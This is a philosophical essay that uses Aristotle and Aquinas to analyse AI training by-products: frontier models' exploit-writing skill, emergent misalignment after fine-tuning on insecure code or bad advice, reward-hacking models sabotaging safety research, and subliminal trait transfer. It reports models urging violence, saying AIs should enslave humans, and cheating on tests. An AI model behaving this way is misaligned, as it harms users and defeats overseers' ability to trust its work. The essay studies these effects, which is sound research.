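An attacker breaks into software by finding a vulnerability (a flaw that someone could misuse) and then developing an exploit (a working way to misuse it). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

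The researchers also compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the experiment was repeated.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. They also point out that the model cannot have remembered flaws that nobody had known about. It may still have learned from its training text how to look for flaws.

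Because Anthropic's statement includes the word "explicitly", it is compatible with some security work in the training mix. Repairing security flaws is an ordinary part of programming, so a company could include such repairs among thousands of programming exercises without thinking of them as training in hacking. If a contractor had supplied exercises in writing exploits, the contractor's art would explain the skill, as with the chemistry exercises imagined earlier, but Anthropic's statement makes that unlikely.

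### How large the jump was

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

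Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to people who would look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

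Becoming more reliable at programming in general could explain a model's jump in exploit development without any special training. An exploit can require many steps that all have to work. If there are 20 steps, raising the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 97% raises the success rate from about 1% to 54%. The same arithmetic would apply if somebody had taught the skill on purpose, so the jump is not evidence either way about whether Anthropic's trainers did so.

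### The same skill at other companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to break into them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a test on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

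AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

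These results show that the skill recurs, but not that models develop it without being trained for it. AISI tested finished models, so it could not tell from its tests what exercises OpenAI had used. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI made only a conditional claim in its earlier work on GPT-5.5, that if hacking skill is a by-product of general improvements, more of it will follow quickly. The Decoder dropped the condition and stated that such skill increasingly emerges as a by-product. Epoch AI's list of tested models includes one called GPT-5.5-cyber, so OpenAI has made at least one version specifically for security work. It would not be surprising if some security exercises had also gone into its general models.

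Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, may be a counterexample. It scored close to the best American models on popular tests of general ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American evaluation of its hacking. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). If hacking skill followed general skill, K3 should have done better. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was also far behind in mathematics. The popular tests may have made K3 look more capable than it was, in which case we would expect its hacking to be weak.

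### Moonshot's attempt to leave the skill out

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to remove hacking skill from K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify it, and it did not want to extend the frontier of hacking ability. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, but kept general programming. Constantin (2026) covers the effect on a hacking test in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column of this table restates each score as odds.

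| Model | Score | Successes for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 0.5 |
| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| K3.1 Pro without it | 81% | 4.3 |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so the material was one source of the skill. Moonshot evidently had exercises of this kind to remove, and whoever designed them deserves some credit for the 9.5-point difference. But most of the improvement did not depend on them, since the model without the material still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57.5 points for the other version.

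This fits Anthropic's explanation quite well. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model was built on the same base as K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Such broad training could also have made the model better at hacking.

The data could still have been a major source of the skill, for two reasons. First, if Maier is right about the base, K3.1 Pro began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and leaving material out of later training does not erase that. K3 may have learned a good deal that it could not yet use. Second, no filter can cleanly separate hacking from programming. Bug reports, repairs and manuals on writing safe code all explain how programs fail, and Moonshot kept general programming material in the training data. Even if a perfect filter had ruled out text about attacks as the source, the skill could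 still have come from text about code.

The translation experiments isolated a source better, because Shao and colleagues trained fresh models and put back one kind of document at a time. A comparable experiment here would train a model from scratch on programming text with no security material, then add repairs, descriptions of flaws and finished exploits separately. It would also need large models, because Briakou and colleagues found that removing translations hurt a small model much more than a larger one, and K3.1 Pro is several hundred times the size of their larger model.

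### One skill with two uses

If finding flaws to repair them takes the same skill as finding flaws to exploit them, then Anthropic did aim at part of what it got, though it called the skill something else. Aristotle discusses skills of this kind in *Metaphysics* IX.2. He says that some powers have only one effect, as a hot thing can heat but cannot cool. The arts, however, can produce opposite effects, so medicine can produce disease as well as health.

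Aristotle explains this by what an art is. Medicine contains an account of health, and the same account makes clear what disease is, since disease is the absence of health. But medicine is concerned with health in its own right and with disease only incidentally. In Θ.5 he says that desire or choice, rather than the art itself, has to determine which of the two is produced.

A security flaw fits this account because it too is an absence, in this case of a check that the program should make. Anyone who understands what a sound program does can recognise the flaw, and the same understanding serves whether they then repair it or sell it. Aristotle holds that only beings with reason have powers over contraries. We need not decide whether a model has reason in his sense, because the user can choose between repairing a flaw and exploiting it. Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws when a user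 directed it to, and the same user could have asked it to repair them.

Exploiting flaws is not strictly the same skill as fixing them. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Aristotle's doctor might have a similar gap in skill. He knows which substances would kill a king, but to poison one he would also have to get past the guards and the taster, which is not part of medicine.

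The gap may close as models improve, because each skill helps with the other. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can confirm that a flaw is real by exploiting it. So defenders also have a reason to want exploits, and repair and attack are less clearly opposed than health and disease.

A model cannot repair an unknown flaw without finding it, so for trainers who want repairs, the ability to find flaws is a conditionally necessary means. The ability to exploit flaws is not, since Opus 4.6 could repair them without it. If this ability nevertheless comes regularly with great skill at programming, it is a by-product. But "by-product of matter" is a slightly awkward label, because the ability seems to follow from what the trainers made rather than what they made it out of, much as the angles of the carpenter's triangular frame follow from its shape.

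### Aquinas on what regularly comes along

Thomas Aquinas, who wrote a commentary on the *Physics* in the thirteenth century, would object to calling such a by-product unintended. In his eighth lecture on book II, he gives examples of incidental effects, such as a quarrel over a house that someone has built or a treasure found by a man digging a grave. He says that an effect outside the agent's intention is incidental only if it happens in few cases. He counts whatever always or frequently accompanies the intended effect as intended too, and thinks it foolish to say that someone intends the one but does not will the other.

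If hacking skill regularly accompanies skill at programming, this rule counts it as intended by every company that trains a model to program well. The rule is somewhat persuasive, since a man who runs a noisy workshop at night cannot excuse the noise by telling his neighbours that he intended only to make chairs.

But most modern philosophers would say that he foresees the noise without intending it. Michael Bratman explains the difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about, rejects plans that would prevent it, and changes course if it doesn't seem to be happening. The man in the workshop does none of this for the noise, and he would carry on sawing if his saw went quiet.

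By Bratman's test, Moonshot did not intend K3.1 Pro to be good at hacking, since the company gave up useful training material to make the model worse at it. Anthropic, by its own account, did not intend Mythos Preview's hacking skill either. A company that noticed its new model writing poor exploits and adjusted the training to fix this would intend the skill, whatever it told the public.

Aquinas allows for something like the modern distinction in his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II.64.7), where he says that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save his own life, and that the death is then outside his intention. One can reconcile this with the lecture by supposing that self-defence does not usually kill anyone. But then someone whose only weapon was nearly always fatal would have to intend the death, and modern proponents of the distinction deny this.

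Another difficulty is that the rule depends on how often a result follows, not on whether the agent knew it would. If translation regularly follows from training on web text, the rule implies that GPT-2's makers intended it to translate French, even though they had tried to filter French out of its training data. That is hard to accept, but the rule is more plausible as a claim about what people are responsible for. Aquinas makes that claim separately in I-II.20.5, where he says that consequences which regularly follow from an act make it better or worse even if the agent did not foresee them.

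Aquinas's rule is the better guide to whether a result is luck, because it repeats Aristotle's point that what regularly follows is not due to chance. Deciding whether a result is a product of art requires the modern sense of intention, since an art explains what its practitioner was trying to make. A company can therefore be responsible for a model's skill at hacking, and unable to call it bad luck, even if the skill is not a product of the company's art.

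### Two servants and one master

Talking about what "the company" was aiming at may also be too simple. Hundreds of people can work on a large model, and an ability that surprises one team may not surprise another. Aquinas gives a similar example in *Summa Theologiae* I.22.2, where he asks whether everything is subject to God's providence. One objection is that nothing foreseen happens by chance, so if God foresees everything, there is no chance. Aquinas answers with a master who sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. Their meeting is chance to the servants, but the master planned it.

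Carlini and colleagues trace the hacking skill to improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Suppose one team improves a model's programming while another trains it to work for hours without help. Neither team is thinking about hacking, and neither improvement would usually produce the skill alone. Their director knows that the two together will produce it, and assigned the work in order to sell the model to an intelligence agency. The skill then arises by chance for each team, as the meeting did for each servant, but the director planned it. If the director's knowledge is reliable, the skill is even a product of art, though neither team has that art.

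The director might instead know that the combination will produce hacking skill but want only a good programmer. This director resembles the developer who leaves translations in the training text without caring about them. The master sends the servants so that they will meet, but this director would give both teams the same instructions even if no hacking skill would result. The director therefore foresees and permits the hacking skill, but nobody plans it.

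Many companies may have nobody like the master in Aquinas's example. One engineer knows what the programming exercises do, another knows what the autonomy training does, and neither has reason to put the two together, so it would be misleading to say that the company knew what they would produce together. A company can plan an ability only if somebody in it, or some group meeting together, connects the causes and acts on the connection. Aquinas's own use of the example differs because he is talking about a God who never fails to connect them.

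### Whether an expected outcome can be luck

OpenAI says it has been preparing since December 2023 for its models to develop advanced hacking abilities. Its safety framework defines a "Critical" level, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Defining this level suggests that OpenAI expects a model may one day reach it.

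Expecting a result can rule out luck only if the person who makes the choice is the one who expects it. A bystander who knows the debtor's habits may see Aristotle's man set off for the market and expect him to get his money, but the man is still lucky, because he went for another reason and did not know the debtor would be there.

Expecting a result may not be enough to stop it from being luck. Suppose a man buys bread in the market every morning and knows that his debtor goes there two or three times a year, so he is fairly sure they will meet eventually. When they do meet and the debtor pays him, the payment is still luck, because he went for bread and going for bread seldom gets him paid. It stops being luck if he starts going to the market to catch the debtor, or if the debtor starts coming every day.

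A laboratory can likewise be confident that some future model will be a capable hacker while having no idea that the next one will be. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI had built the test because it expected models to improve, so only the date surprised it. Similarly, if the kind of training that produced Mythos Preview seldom puts a model seven months ahead of the trend, the timing could have been luck for Anthropic even though the ability was not.

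This defence gets weaker with each model that has the skill. By October 2026, a company training a strong programming model had good reason to expect that model to be able to hack. Moonshot did expect it. It left out the cyberattack material, measured the remaining skill at 81%, and published the weights in November. That skill was an unwanted by-product, but it was not luck, because Moonshot had foreseen it, reduced it and decided to accept what was left.

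## Broad misconduct after training on insecure code

Moonshot expected its programming model to be able to hack, but nobody seems to have expected the result that Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained a language model to write unsafe software, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to software. They first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" usually means behaviour at odds with what a model's makers and users want. Unlike translation or hacking, it is more a change of disposition than a new skill, since a large language model can already write a villain's lines when asked.

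### Six thousand pieces of faulty code

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests of the same kind, as the researchers had trained it to do.

They also asked it eight unrelated questions. The model advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the remaining answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time,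 and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In a supplement, Betley and colleagues report almost no effect in the smaller GPT-4o-mini and very little in the older GPT-3.5.

Three control groups did not develop this broad misconduct. The first was trained in the same way on secure code. The second was trained to obey harmful requests, and it did obey them. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in its training examples had asked for the code, for example to use in a security class.

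Other researchers soon found the effect with different data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when they trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training drew on something already in the model.

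### Villains learned from ordinary text

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see what it did. The feature with the most control over misalignment was the one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

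According to Wang and colleagues, a model that learns to predict a great deal of text learns to write many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the villains because they make bad code more probable, which lowers the loss. They argue that the misconduct spreads because villains also do many things besides writing bad code.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen easily. Suppose a model contains only two characters, a villain and an honest assistant, and that each example changes the odds between them:

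new odds of villain = old odds × (probability that the villain would write this) ÷ (probability that the assistant would)

If the odds of villain to assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and the villain would hide a flaw in half of all programs but the assistant in only 1%, each faulty program multiplies the odds by 50. After three, the odds are 125 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, and the odds would not change. Real training is less sensitive. By the formula, one faulty program in six would be enough to favour the villain, but Wang and colleagues saw only mild misalignment when three quarters of the programs were faulty, though a quarter was enough for health advice.

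Work from 2026 supports the idea that the villains come from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can extract the relevant structure from a model before anyone has made a misaligned version of it. This is good evidence that the structure is a cause of the misconduct and not just a description of it afterwards. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that making a model broadly misaligned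 is easier than confining the misconduct to one task.

### Spread from cheating

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar spread in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The models were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. They went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread.

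Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. Its misconduct in other situations increased as it began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. However, they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from describing cheating as acceptable. In a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. The evidence that learning to cheat leads to broader misconduct is therefore more mixed than the evidence about bad advice.

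### Which frequency matters

The test for chance, whether something comes about "for the most part", should be applied to GPT-4o's lasting tendency to give harmful answers rather than to each answer. If the model gives them only 20% of the time, it still has the tendency, just as a man who stammers in one sentence out of five has a stammer even while he is speaking fluently. The share of harmful answers measures how strong the tendency is, and counting how many models acquire it from this kind of training shows whether it is regular. Even a 20% tendency shows itself quickly, since ten independent answers would include at least one harmful one about 89% of the time.

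By this count, the effect is regular in large models and exceptional in some small ones. Connell calls this kind of regularity "conditional frequency" in *Aristotle's Explanations of Monstrous Births and Deformities in Generation of Animals*. Having a child is rare, but a woman who has one will for the most part have a human child. Similarly, few people train models on covertly harmful help, but a large model trained on it usually becomes misaligned.

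*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes how robust the effect is. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, but the results depended heavily on minor features of the data. For example, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, as Wang and colleagues had also found with 120 samples of secure code. In the 2026 experiments, much of this rapid correction depended on the lengths of the responses.

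Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the pass mark. Across 8 models and 13 sets of training data, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had also found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. So it is safer to say that such training regularly leads to some kind of broad misconduct than to say that it regularly leads to any particular kind.

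### Whether the code or its purpose matters

Someone could aim to make a model malicious, for instance by secretly adding bad examples to a company's training data, but Betley and colleagues did not. They wanted the model to write insecure code and expected it to learn only that. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes the discovery as an accident, and noticing the effect may well have been good luck for the researchers, but the effect did not depend on anyone noticing it. Researchers now produce misaligned models on purpose to study them, and in those cases the misalignment is a product of art in Aristotle's sense.

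The proper cause is harder to identify. It can't simply be training on insecure code, because bad medical advice has the same effect and insecure code that a user asked for does not. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. That intent belongs to the character whose replies the model is learning to write, not to the researchers, who were doing an experiment with both sets of code. Similarly, a grammarian who misspells a word to show a pupil a common mistake has not made a slip, although the letters are the same as in a real one.

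*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a related idea without fine-tuning, by putting eight pieces of bad advice into a model's prompt before asking it a question. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, the model's own answers were misaligned 32% of the time for financial advice and 34% for sports advice. When the same words appeared as documents, the rate was about 1%. So the effect depends on who seems to be giving the bad advice as well as on the advice itself.

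"Signs of a malicious author" is probably a better description of the cause than "harmful help that the user did not ask for", because it covers all these cases. The second description fits the code and the bad advice, and it does not require the model to understand anyone's intentions. It could also explain why adding a request for insecure code matters, since the request changes the text of the example. But it fits another experiment less well. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model that they had told to be evil. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but they did no harm to the user. The fine-tuned model still became misaligned, mostly when questions had a format similar to the training data.

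The timing of the harmless explanation also matters. Including it in the training examples prevented the spread of misconduct, but teaching a model beforehand to approve of cheating made the spread worse. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents, which said that cheating on tests helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

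### Slips and monstrous births

In *Physics* II.8 Aristotle argues that nature can fail as art does. A grammarian makes a mistake in writing, and a doctor pours out the wrong dose. Each was trying to do something and failed, so a mistake is evidence of a purpose. In the same way, if cattle with human faces ever existed, as Empedocles said, they were failed attempts at something else, and came about because some principle like seed had been corrupted.

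*Generation of Animals* IV.3–4 explains how such a failure happens. Aristotle thinks that the father's semen carries movements that shape material from the mother. If the movements master the material, the child resembles the father. If they fail in some respect, that feature changes into its opposite or reverts to that of an earlier ancestor. If they fail altogether, only an animal of no particular kind is left. In the translation in *The Complete Aristotle*, people then say that a child has the head of a ram or a bull. In IV.4 Aristotle places the cause in the material and the developing embryo. For example, two yolks in one egg with no membrane between them produce a chick with one head, four legs and four wings. His theory of inheritance is wrong, but it clearly illustrates a form failing to control its matter.

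The picture suggests that GPT-4o's makers had shaped a model full of different characters into a helpful assistant, and that training on faulty code weakened this shaping and let one of the older characters come through. Because the malicious answers are coherent, the result is more like a child who takes after a grandparent than like a shapeless animal.

However, Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that had not been trained as an assistant. It gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did, though they warn that this test made it hard to distinguish insecure code from broader misconduct. If there was no assistant to weaken, losing control of the matter cannot be the whole explanation. One could reply that even this model would normally continue a program as an honest programmer would, and that the training weakened this habit instead.

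### Causes inside and outside the thing

Strictly speaking, a deformed calf is contrary to nature for Aristotle rather than spontaneous. At the end of *Physics* II.6 he says that what comes about contrary to nature has an internal cause, while a spontaneous result, such as a falling stone hitting a man, has an external one.

Scholars disagree about which things Aristotle has in mind. Nieto, in *Three Notes on the Distinction Between Chance and Luck*, explains that Aquinas and Albert the Great thought he meant a man born with a sixth finger. Their Latin translation contained an extra word, "difference", which led them to read the remark as a contrast between luck, with an external cause, and spontaneity, with an internal one. This reading contradicts Aristotle's definition of the spontaneous a few lines earlier. Ross saw the contradiction but thought the remark was about animals that arise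 from mud, because a spontaneous result should look like something aimed at, and a deformed animal does not.

Nieto replies that bad luck also doesn't look like something aimed at. He adds that Aristotle, in his biological works, often calls deformed animals "contrary to nature" but never says this of animals without parents. Nieto's reading seems better. Albert himself doubted that a sixth finger was properly due to chance. He preferred to say that too much material gave an "occasion" for it, as a sailor's absence does for a shipwreck.

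A model has no nature in Aristotle's sense, so its misconduct can be contrary only to what its makers wanted. But his distinction between internal and external causes still applies. The faulty code is an external cause that starts the change. If the persona explanation is right, the change spreads so far because of something internal, the characters the model learned earlier. That would make the misconduct more like the calf than the falling stone. If someone had instead slipped hundreds of violent answers into the training data, those examples would explain the violence directly, and its cause would be external.

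### Bad luck, failure or a regular result

The misconduct was not bad luck for the trainers, because it regularly follows when large models learn from insecure code. It does resemble bad luck in that it is harmful and came incidentally from something they chose to do. The same training seldom makes GPT-4o-mini malicious, so bad luck would better describe that result.

Whether the broad misconduct is a failure of art depends on what the trainers were trying to make. Betley and colleagues succeeded in making a model that writes insecure code. If they also wanted the model to stay otherwise unchanged, they failed at that. Even so, they differed from Aristotle's doctor, who knows the right dose and pours out the wrong one, because nobody in their position knew that this training would have such broad effects.

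The misconduct is best described as a regular result whose proper cause was unknown at the time. Of the seven verdicts, it fits "by-product of matter", provided that the matter includes the characters already in the model. Aristotle allows for something similar in *Generation of Animals* IV.4, where he says that a result contrary to nature is less monstrous if it happens regularly. His example is a vine called "capneos", or smoky, which often bears black grapes, so nobody considers them a monstrosity.

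Connell thinks that regularity only makes deformities seem less monstrous. Aristotle observes that they are more common in animals that bear many young at once, because the embryos get in each other's way. We can therefore predict where deformities are more likely, but each is still a failure to form a complete animal. Similarly, the misconduct of a model that was supposed to be a safe assistant can be both a regular by-product and a failure of art.

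A company that made this mistake today would be more like the doctor. Suppose it fine-tunes a medical assistant on advice that nobody has checked, and the assistant becomes malicious. The company could have known that bad advice has this effect. It could also have looked for early signs. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which their tests did not yet detect any misconduct.

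## Odd habits picked up from unrelated training signals

Some habits seem unconnected to anything in the training signal, unlike the malice GPT-4o learned from visibly bad advice. In one case, described in *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, July 2025), a language model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. In another, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and the company explained why in 2026. Researchers have traced both habits further than most, so the two cases show how a precise explanation can replace a vague one.

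### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the owl experiment with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 of the answers that contained only three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on these lists without mentioning owls, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. The word "owl" appeared in 1.3% of answers before the fine-tuning and in up to 21.4% afterwards.

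Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and the student starting with the same weights. This is evidence against the numbers containing a code for owls, because any model that was good with numbers should be able to learn from such a code, whatever weights it started with.

### Why imitation brings the preference along

A short derivation shows why the starting point matters. Call the shared starting weights w, and suppose that someone makes the teacher like owls by moving its weights a small step d, to w + d. Let J be the matrix that records how fast each output on the number task changes with each weight. Then, for a small step,

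teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ Jd

Training the student to imitate the teacher shrinks this difference. If the loss is half the squared difference, one step downhill from w is

student's step = step size × JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare this step with the teacher's, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products. The total is positive if the steps point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. Leaving out the step size, it is

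d · JᵀJd = (Jd) · (Jd) = |Jd|²

The overlap is the squared length of Jd, which is never negative. So the student's first step cannot lead away from the teacher's, whatever the lists are about. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its numbers.

A toy model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and its output on the number task is a + 3b. The preference rises fastest if a increases twice as much as b, so the teacher's step is d = (0.2, 0.1). This step raises the teacher's preference for owls by 0.5 and happens to raise its number output by 0.5 too. The student trains only on the number output, for which J = (1, 3). Then JᵀJd = (0.5, 1.5), and its dot product with d is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, the square of the change in number output. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.05, 0.15). Its number output now matches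 the teacher's, and its preference for owls has risen by 0.25, half as much as the teacher's.

A student with a different starting point would have a different J. If its number output were a − 3b, matching the same rise of 0.5 would change its weights by (0.05, −0.15) and lower its liking for owls by 0.05.

The derivation covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. Its guarantee that the liking for owls will not fall holds only if d is the direction in which that liking rises fastest, as in the example. After long training, a teacher's weights will have changed in other ways too. The teacher that Nief and colleagues used had the same weights as the student but was instructed to love owls. Applying the derivation to that teacher requires the extra, though plausible, assumption that the instruction changes its numbers roughly as a small change of weights towards owls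 would.

### Settings that block the effect

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each large matrix of weights W₀ as it is and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers. The table gives the share of answers that named the animal.

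| Animal | Before | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 10.6% | 1.2% |

With full fine-tuning the effect disappeared. The researchers suggest that at some ranks the student learns to match the teacher's digits in a way that is entangled with the preference, instead of simply memorising how often each digit occurs. They do not explain why this happens only at some ranks. Their result is compatible with the derivation, which gives the direction of a first step but little information about the size of the effect. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so the result may not hold for its models, on which Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results.

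The effect also depended on the prompt. The student reached 21.4% only when the test began with the same words as the training examples, which identified the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When the test identified the same student as ChatGPT, the rate was 1.6%. In the experiments with cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while switching them on at all the other words did not.

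In *Physics* II.3, Aristotle distinguishes potential causes from actual ones. A builder is a potential cause of a house, and an actual cause only while building it. The LoRA weights are likewise a potential cause of talk about owls, and they become an actual cause when the prompt contains the right words.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that nobody deliberately trained into ChatGPT. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

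The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in answers written with the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality for ChatGPT, and it came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

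The instruction explained some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, a training score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the answers with the creatures. The trainers had not realised this.

Even a slight preference of this kind can compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that an answer contains a goblin metaphor start at 1 to 1,000, and each round of training raises them by 10%. After 50 rounds the odds are about 117 to 1,000, so more than one answer in ten contains one.

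The trainers applied this reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread to those answers and then grew stronger because trainers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

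This is the opposite of what happened with the owls, whose influence was mostly limited to the prompt used in training. Reusing answers may partly explain this, since it can put goblins in examples unrelated to the Nerdy style. But OpenAI saw the parallel rise while tracking the reinforcement learning itself, so reuse is probably not the whole explanation.

### From an incidental cause to a proper one

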